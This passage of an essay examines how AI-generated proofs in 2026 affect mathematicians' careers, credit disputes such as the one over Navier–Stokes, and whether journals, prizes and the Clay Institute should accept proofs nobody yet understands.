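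The definitions were still useful. Dozens of papers have cited the preprint, and other people wrote a 700-page book that filled in much of the background it skipped. So mathematicians do some valuable work for little credit. But in Bessis's other example, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that someone younger would write out the proof. He later realised that claiming the result had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Jaffe and Quinn described the same problem in 1993. It could recur even with complete AI proofs, because few people get jobs for explaining a theorem that a company has already announced.

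In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University gives a similar account in more economic terms. He calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product. Grants and publication counts reward theorems, but in his view nothing directly rewards understanding. He cites a study that credited the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of the United Kingdom's economic output in 2023, and points out that no such study estimates the monetary value of understanding.

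AI is now making theorems very easy to produce. Collas argues that companies can produce correct results while leaving researchers to read them, repair them, connect them to earlier work and teach them. He calls this an externality, the economist's term for a burden that one party's activity places on others. He also says that AI companies had to commission new texts from mathematicians because models trained on published papers and online forums did not perform well enough. If so, the companies also depend on people who can explain mathematics.

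Collas overstates when he says that nothing pays for understanding directly. He counts teaching as part of the residue, but universities pay lecturers to help other people understand. Still, a salary for teaching calculus doesn't give anyone a reason to study a recent proof.

### Who set the rewards

Collas thinks this problem existed before AI, which "called the bluff". Levent Doğan makes much the same point in a reply that Proofs and Prompts published. Departments count papers, hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, and students hear "publish or perish" long before they have a career. Doğan thinks it would be strange for mathematicians to blame machines for producing output efficiently after spending decades building institutions that reward it.

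Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, agrees with the Fields medallists that AI companies don't share the goal of understanding, but he thinks mathematicians don't consistently share it either (*Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, 2026). The medallists had called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and Pachter responds with cases of neglect, several from the study of fluids. In 1958 Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have a unique solution for all time. She was shortlisted for that year's Fields Medals but did not win. When Karen Uhlenbeck, who later became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, applied for jobs, she heard that "people did not hire women".

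These cases concern discrimination rather than rewards for publishing, so they don't directly support Doğan's argument. But they suggest that, long before AI could prove theorems, mathematics was losing people who could have added to the field's understanding.

The old rewards may also have produced a narrow kind of understanding. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) that he has often seen mathematicians at every level fail to explain to someone slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. He thinks the profession has steered people towards technical expertise and away from a bigger vision. He hopes AI will help people get past the first natural conjecture they can't prove.

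AI may still do harm. A badly designed reward system can have a useful side effect, and AI can remove that benefit no matter who designed the system. But who designed it does affect the choice of remedy. Calegari points out that mathematicians have much more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies.

### What early-career mathematicians say

The best evidence that the rewards are already losing their force comes from a survey. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on 29 October 2026. They collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports these results:

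| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They were reacting mainly to events of the summer and early autumn, such as the Jacobian counterexample. Their opinions may have changed considerably since.

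The survey has other limits. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that respondents chose to take part, that most were in the United States, and that Brandenberger and her colleagues don't present them as a representative sample. According to DeepTech, the three students first planned a small questionnaire for their own department, to support a letter about the problems AI was causing, but it then spread to other universities. People who were already worried about AI had more reason to fill it in.

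The 70% also includes people whose chance of staying fell only slightly, and it measures expectations rather than departures. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu, whom Coda Story identifies as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, predicts that early-career mathematicians will "leave en masse" within five years. The survey makes this prediction more plausible, but it doesn't show that they have started to leave in large numbers. Over the summer, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress, including incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

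The most popular reasons respondents gave for choosing mathematics were to understand a subject deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. So these young mathematicians seem broadly to share the medallists' view of what mathematics is for.

Yet more than half said they would leave if the only research left were digesting and explaining AI proofs, even though that work consists almost entirely of understanding things. Some of their objections were practical. They doubted any funder would support large numbers of young people to explain what machines had already proved, and they expected AI to take over that work too. But one respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but people who have never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. At least some of these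 mathematicians apparently want to reach understanding through their own work, not just to have it. Weatherall and Wolfson thought even an ideal AI prover would not provide this.

Some respondents thought their training was already suffering. Doctoral students complained that their supervisors often answered questions by telling them to ask an AI system. Others said professors had repeatedly sent them AI-generated proofs to check. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, a guide for graduate students, Tarik Aougab (2026) reports hearing that some advisers tell students to stop reading and practising mathematics in the old way. Aougab thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out. Research mathematicians rarely need to solve integration exercises by hand, but doing them was part of how they learned.

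Many young mathematicians nevertheless feel that they have to use AI. More than 60% of survey respondents who used it for research paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month from their modest stipends on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this less to enthusiasm than to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

### Why Gowers did not sign

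Motives like these led Timothy Gowers not to sign the medallists' declaration, which he thought implied that problem solvers like him have the wrong temperament. About 25 years earlier, his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" had argued that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems to those who mainly want to understand. Gowers thinks having people all along this spectrum has been good for mathematics.

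His account helps explain the indirect harm. A mathematician who mainly wants to solve a problem may spend years learning the surrounding subject because the solution requires it. If an AI system is likely to solve the problem first, the mathematician loses that reason to study and doesn't learn the subject. Someone who wants to understand the subject for its own sake still has a reason to study it. The harm could therefore be greatest among people who never thought of understanding as their goal.

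People can still learn from problems that others have already solved. As a boy, Gowers learned a lot from a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier. But few employers will pay a researcher to spend years rediscovering a published answer.

Gowers suspects that most of the signatories were worried less about what individuals learn than about the understanding that mathematicians build up collectively.

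### A literature with fewer readers

The classification of finite simple groups suggests how a field's collective understanding can shrink after a success. Calegari writes that much of the interest in the subject faded after Daniel Gorenstein announced the theorem in 1983. With the famous problem gone, most mathematicians turned to other things, although rich questions remained, including John Conway's favourite, why the Monster group exists at all. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon worked on a revised version of the proof, a task Calegari thinks would be fairly thankless if group theorists had nothing else left to do.

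This resembles what happened to foliations after Thurston proved the main theorems. People did the proving in both cases, so a field can lose its researchers even when machines aren't involved. AI could make this happen in more fields at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin found that OpenAI's October release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career. Calegari imagines a group theorist in 1970 finding the entire classification smudged and scattered across the office floor.

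If AI systems keep adding theorems to such fields while people leave them, the literature will grow but fewer experts will be able to read it. Jun-Yong Park of the University of Sydney argues in *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) that nobody could quickly reverse this, because training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years and students have to learn from people who already have the expertise. Park expects the decline to be slow and hard to notice. A department leaves a post empty, drops a foundational course and admits one fewer doctoral student, and each decision seems reasonable at the time.

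Losing experts may matter less now if AI can do some of their work, as Axiom's agents did when they repaired the classification. But people directed those agents, and somebody still had to know what the theorem should say.

Park worries most that once machines can both find and check proofs, administrators will conclude that "human comprehension no longer needs to be paid for". One survey respondent imagined a university choosing between paying $40,000 a year for a postdoc and buying $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. Nearly 70% of respondents feared that money for pure mathematics would move to private AI laboratories.

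So far this is mostly a forecast. Park's example of a university making deep cuts is West Virginia University, which voted in September 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics. It did so to close a budget deficit, when AI systems could not yet write research proofs. The decision shows that a university will make such cuts, but not that AI leads to them. Ravi Vakil's statement in July that AI was already being used as an excuse for cuts is more relevant, but it does not indicate how large they are.

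In mid-October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for understanding AI proofs. It is meant to support workshops, check AI-assisted results and develop standards. A commenter on Tao's blog, quoted by DeepTech, complained that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs and do little about permanent jobs.

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) gives several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians. Universities change slowly and will probably go on wanting human teachers. Donors have endowed many posts for academic mathematics, and a university generally can't use that money for anything else. People with doctorates in mathematics have also done well outside academia. These are good reasons to think that mathematics departments will survive, but weaker reasons to think that they will keep their expertise,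 since a university could fill an endowed post for decades with people who teach calculus well and never read a new proof.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Competition for credit also affects what mathematicians are willing to tell each other. Thurston revived interest in his subject by explaining how he thought and leaving some theorems for others. Mathematicians risk less credit by sharing an idea when a listener needs months to turn it into a proof, but AI can shorten that to days.

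DeepTech describes one case from the survey's appendix. A research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and they all agreed to tackle it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they had become wary of discussing current work at conferences or on social media, and some no longer listed future research directions at the end of their papers.

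The best-known dispute of this kind, over the Navier–Stokes equations, is about work that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had not yet published. Both AI-assisted groups built on the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which is how open sharing is supposed to work. Buckmaster credits the pair with the basic idea and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

By Buckmaster's account, he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September because rumours were spreading and Alpöge had heard that information about their progress had reached the company. On 6 September, people at OpenAI told him that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. This alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that route. He says they first told him that the model had been given only the statement of the problem, but he learned during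 the call that a whole team had been working on it and had given the model easier problems first. He says they eventually agreed that the first prompt had been sent only in the previous few days, after news of his work had reached OpenAI.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster says people at the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked whether it had been trained on those sessions. He writes that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone. This is one side's account of private conversations.

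The case would matter for open sharing even if OpenAI never saw any of the drafts. A company that can set thousands of agents to work on a problem may need only a rumour that a certain approach is succeeding. A human rival who heard the same rumour would probably need months to catch up. This gives people a reason to keep quiet about which approaches look promising, although beginners in a field badly need that information.

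The race also made the published mathematics harder to understand. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the AI-written proofs readable, but he says outside pressure led him and Alpöge to release their papers early. In November he told an audience at MIT that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding", according to Jennifer Chu's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026).

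Faster tools don't force people to behave like this. Aluna Rizzoli found the object in the Monster group that colleagues were still looking for and could have published first, but invited them to write a joint paper instead, as one of them recounts in Monash Lens. The survey's anecdote about the visitor shows that not everyone does the same, and two companies competing for publicity have less reason to be patient with each other than colleagues do.

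### Rewarding explanations

If a new theorem no longer shows that its author understands a field, universities will need other evidence of understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea. Sanderson makes videos about mathematics for the public and admits that the proposal could look self-serving, though he works outside academia and doesn't need academic credit.

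A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after readers have seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can begin with the definition. The explanation may even start from a slightly wrong idea and then correct it. To explain why consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square, a writer could begin with the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16, ask what turns each square into the next, and only then introduce the L-shaped layers. The writer should also explain why the theorem is worth asking about.

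One of Sanderson's examples is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide that Gowers edited. Gowers estimated that it took about half his working time for five years, and said he probably wouldn't have had the chance to do it without a Fields Medal. Someone looking for a first job could hardly have spent that much time on it.

Sanderson concedes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", so committees would have to rely on judgement. He thinks they can still ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from. The larger difficulty is that AI may learn to write good explanations too. Written exposition would then stop being reliable evidence of understanding, as proofs have.

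Etingof and Gerovitch have a better answer to this problem. They want universities to give less weight to papers when they hire and train mathematicians, and more to talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. It is much harder to pass off somebody else's understanding as your own when people can ask follow-up questions. They see this change as part of a move away from an "ownership culture" built on being first and publishing a lot. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) similarly suggests that mathematicians may have tied the worth of their work too closely to results and displays of individual ability.

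Judging people in person also risks prejudice, and the history Pachter recounts is a reason to take that risk seriously. Employers who thought women should not be mathematicians could easily have decided that a woman's talk lacked vision. A proved theorem at least gives someone without connections an achievement that strangers can check, even if proving theorems didn't protect Uhlenbeck from prejudice. Universities that rely more on interviews and talks would need some way to guard against it.

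Park suggests paying for understanding directly, through "comprehension residencies" at mathematical institutes. Residents would reconstruct and simplify major AI proofs, and the institute would expect an explanation instead of a publication. This would partly address Collas's complaint that nobody funds such work. But more than half the survey's respondents would leave mathematics if such work were the only research left, so residencies probably could not replace ordinary research careers.

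Calegari's proposal may suit those people better. He wants departments to hire mathematicians who return to supposedly finished fields and use the new tools to investigate them further. These mathematicians would have to understand the existing theorems to find new questions, so understanding would again be a by-product of work that universities pay for.

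## Should proofs that nobody understands be published, rewarded and built upon?

Universities may take years to change whom they hire, but journals and prize committees have to decide much sooner what to do with existing proofs. Gamburd thinks these decisions matter more than anything a machine produces. He places the turning point for mathematics at the moment its institutions accept a proof that nobody can follow, meaning that a journal publishes it, a prize rewards it and other mathematicians build on it.

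Institutions could adopt one of three policies. Under a check-only policy, they would treat a theorem like any other once a proof assistant has accepted the proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Under a deferred-credit policy, they would also accept the theorem as true and let people use it, but would withhold prizes and full credit until somebody explains the proof. Under an explain-first policy, which is Gamburd's, mathematicians would not count a result as part of their subject until somebody understands it and "can show the next person why".

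Gamburd's rule requires only one person who understands the proof and can pass it on, and he agrees that a formal proof settles whether the statement is true. He also cites a stricter rule from René Thom, a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that it is unethical for researchers to use a result whose proof they don't understand, unless they want to disprove it. Taken literally, Thom's rule would stop almost everyone from citing the classification of finite simple groups.

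In his August essay, Tao suggested that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Asking for a talk has an advantage over asking for a readable paper, because a speaker who has to answer questions can't hide the hard steps as easily. Tao warns that AI can polish a text until the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy, removing the apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas that show readers where to slow down.

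But it seems wrong to insist that the *authors* give the talk. Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and eleven days later Jack Thorne lectured on it in Cambridge. If an expert can explain a theorem, readers shouldn't mind that the expert didn't find the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof under each policy

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September with 616,000 lines of Lean. The policies would have treated it roughly like this:

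| Policy | People may build on it from | Full credit from |
|---|---|---|
| Check-only | Mid-September | Mid-September |
| Deferred credit | Mid-September | November |
| Explain-first | November | November |

The September date depends on outside checks. Gamburd reports that somebody outside OpenAI rebuilt the Lean proof and audited its axioms by 17 September. Three days later he still knew of no announcement that an outsider had compared the formal statements with the Clay Mathematics Institute's own. So even a check-only policy would have needed a few careful readers. The November date is when Lei and Ren published their simplified proof, the earliest point at which one could reasonably say somebody had explained the whole argument.

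A check-only policy is quick, and its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the author's reputation. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean code, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

However, it gives people little reason to explain anything. Bhattacharya, in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, argues that once a machine has reached a result, people have less incentive to find a more illuminating proof, because "the prestige all comes from being first". Lei and Ren did spend the autumn on such a proof while disclaiming any original contribution, but their problem was one of the most famous in mathematics.

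A check-only standard also penalises people who take time to explain their proofs. According to Scientific American, Alpöge and Buckmaster were still rewriting their verified Euler proof for readers when rumours of it reached OpenAI. If credit goes to the first proof that compiles, they would have done better to release theirs at once and leave the rewriting to somebody else.

Under deferred credit, Lei and Ren would have shared the credit for the theorem. Jaffe and Quinn proposed nearly the reverse in 1993, when insights were coming faster than proofs and they wanted much of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof. Proofs are now coming faster than insights, so the same reasoning supports giving credit to whoever explains them.

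Rewarding explanations requires someone to judge them. In September the economist Robin Hanson proposed that mathematicians give higher standing and better jobs to anyone who fills important gaps in their understanding, even when an AI system had already proved the theorems. He withdrew the idea within hours, arguing that mathematicians have good ways of agreeing about proofs but few ways of agreeing about anything else. Gamburd takes this as a reason to rely on acceptance, which mathematicians already know how to grant or refuse. But his rule would also require them to decide when someone has explained a proof, so Hanson's objection applies to it too.

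For Navier–Stokes, explaining first would have meant a delay of about two months, which is a minor drawback for a result with little direct practical use. The bigger problem is that people often come to understand a theorem by using it. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol used OpenAI's construction largely as a black box, without verifying it, and showed why it can't work without an outside force. Gamburd himself praises how openly they described their use of AI, but a strict rule against building on unexplained proofs would have discouraged their paper, which was one of the first to explain anything about this proof.

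### What institutions have decided

The learned societies responded first. Gamburd records that the American Mathematical Society welcomed the news on 8 September as "a milestone advance in human knowledge". Two days later the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics. The statement said that the strategy closely followed one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that mathematicians would have to settle questions of authorship and credit. It described OpenAI's use of a model that outsiders can't access as "a major problem". It said cautiously that the problem "may finally have been resolved", but it celebrated the result without asking for anyone to explain the proof first.

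The Clay Mathematics Institute has been more cautious. On 11 September it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute listed both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as "Active" on 23 November. MathWorld itself lists the Riemann hypothesis as solved.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from September 2018, sets out what has to happen before anyone receives $1 million:

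1. A suitable outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, publishes a complete solution.
2. At least two years pass.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The institute decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.

The Riemann proof hasn't met the first condition. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that Alpöge posted it on his personal website as formal code, without a conventional research paper. If a journal published a full written proof in mid-2027, the institute could not consider it before mid-2029. The institute can relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is likely to be correct, but the rules don't provide for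 a shorter wait.

These rules do not mention understanding. As evidence of general acceptance, the institute may look at articles, books, conferences and awards, and a theorem that everybody trusts but nobody understands could have all of these. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, closes much of this gap. It calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It concedes that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, and says that their principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

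That phrase fits how acceptance used to work better than it fits what happened in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, though nobody could yet explain it. The institute has now made its position clear. It celebrates the theorem but is withholding the money for now, which amounts to deferring credit.

Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a partial precedent. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its prize for the proof only in 2010, after other people had written out the argument, but Perelman understood the proof from the start.

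Under the rules, the institute also pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else had already published, and it may include that person in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore share a Navier–Stokes prize. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim one. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may pay nobody.

### Journals and libraries

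The *Annals of Mathematics* has had a rule on computer-assisted proofs since it considered Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to Gamburd, the journal will consider such proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems if referees check the human part of the argument in the traditional way and an interested person can "readily check that the code is essentially operating as claimed".

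The editors had in mind proofs like Hales's, in which people reduce a problem to a calculation and a computer carries it out. Gamburd argues that for Navier–Stokes the rule would require people to referee the 166 written pages, whoever wrote them, and would not allow the Lean code as a substitute. The original Riemann archive has no written argument to referee, so a text like Liu's would have to come first.

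The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* makes a similar but less strict recommendation, that professional organisations set standards for automated results. These standards "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, and outside review before submission. The declaration also says that results should continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. Human authors would remain solely responsible for correctness and citations, and nobody should credit an AI system as an author.

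Describing a proof's central arguments is much easier than providing the understanding Gamburd wants. The team behind the 200-terabyte colouring proof could describe its central argument in a paragraph without explaining the result. Journals can therefore apply the Leiden standard more easily, but a determined author could meet it without helping readers much.

In Mathlib, Lean's shared library, checking a proof is already separate from adopting it. Code must at least compile, and volunteers then review whether its definitions are general enough for other people to use and whether anyone will be able to maintain it. The Riemann archive could therefore use Mathlib and contain a correct proof without belonging in the library, though a shorter, better organised version might eventually be accepted.

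### More proofs than readers

Every policy that asks for an explanation needs people to read proofs, and there are too few readers. Tao describes a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI systems produce proofs faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. Journals, prizes and rules about priority date from the time of scarcity. Referees are volunteers who get almost no credit, and Scientific American reported in June that editors were already overloaded.

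OpenAI's release of 6 October shows that producing a research paper can now take people less effort than reading one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems to produce the 722 papers. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

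An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that 300 results each need 100 hours of expert reading, and that 20 experts can each spare five hours a week:

```
300 results × 100 hours        = 30,000 hours of reading
20 experts × 5 hours a week    = 100 hours a week
30,000 ÷ 100                   = 300 weeks
```

The experts would need nearly six years to read the first 300 results. If another 300 arrived every year, they would never finish, because 20 people at this rate manage only 5,200 hours of reading a year. If better explanations cut the reading time to 10 hours per result, the experts could read the first 300 in 30 weeks. They could also read only the 15 most interesting results and finish in 15 weeks, but they would have to judge which those were before reading the proofs.

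Under explain-first, most of these 300 results would wait for years, even if people were sure they were true. The delay would be shortest for famous theorems, which attract readers quickly, and longest for a modest lemma that one engineer or number theorist needs. Under deferred credit, people could immediately use every result that has a sound formal proof. But no policy based on computer checking can help with the roughly 400 October papers that came without Lean code until somebody formalises or reads them.

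On 1 October the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. In its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions across all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

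One month is too short to judge the cap, and nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without it. But the cap limits only the number of papers, whether or not anyone understands them. It could delay a careful mathematician with three good papers and still let through two that their submitter has never read. At this rate, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's October papers, but the company put them on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the cap doesn't apply.

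OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on advice from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Gamburd lists Gowers among the group's unpaid members. The release included procedures for revising and citing the papers, and OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future. Complaints about missing credit followed, which suggests that advice alone was not enough.

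Tao thinks journals could use AI tools to filter out papers with inadequate verification, missing attributions or incoherent writing, much as editors now use plagiarism detectors. This would save experts' time for papers worth reading, though he doesn't think a filter can replace human referees.

### Whom the rules would affect

Gamburd believes mathematicians have real bargaining power, because AI companies want mathematicians to recognise their results. He suggests that mathematicians cooperate only with companies that respect certain conditions, such as saying where a result came from and not racing their own users to publish. He notes that OpenAI gave up its claim to priority for the Euler result within two days.

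Another of Gamburd's examples counts against an explain-first rule. On 23 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council that "one of our models solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems", although no journal had published the proof and no prize committee had accepted it. A postdoc with an unexplained computer-checked theorem has no such audience and needs the publication. The rule could therefore be hardest on the people with the least power, unless journals and funders also help them find readers.

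A better way to influence companies may be to expect them to arrange explanations. MathWorld describes a recent attempt. On 26 October OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous version of a theory from particle physics and then a proof that its particles can't be arbitrarily light. It also named a group led by the physicist David Gross to examine and explain the work, and on 10 November the group reported on the Lean proof. The company chose its own explainers, which is a weakness, but at least it didn't leave the job entirely to volunteers.

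Deferred credit looks like the best general policy. It discards no true results, and it reserves a reward for the people who explain them. An archive could label a theorem "proved, not yet explained" after experts had checked its statement, and papers that relied on the theorem could repeat the label. Tao's essay mentions two projects that might divide the work. Palomar, a registry of formal proofs, could record that a theorem is true, and *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal of video talks, could publish the explanation and credit whoever gives it.

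Explain-first still makes sense for prizes and textbooks, where the purpose is to honour or teach ideas and waiting does little harm. Check-only is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true. Many theorems would probably keep the "not yet explained" label permanently, but labelling them this way would be more honest than ignoring them or pretending that somebody had read them.

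None of these policies can make a solved problem open again. Hugo Duminil-Copin declared his field "annihilated" before a journal had accepted or rejected the October papers. If announcements like that drive people out of a field, rules about publication and credit will come too late to keep them.
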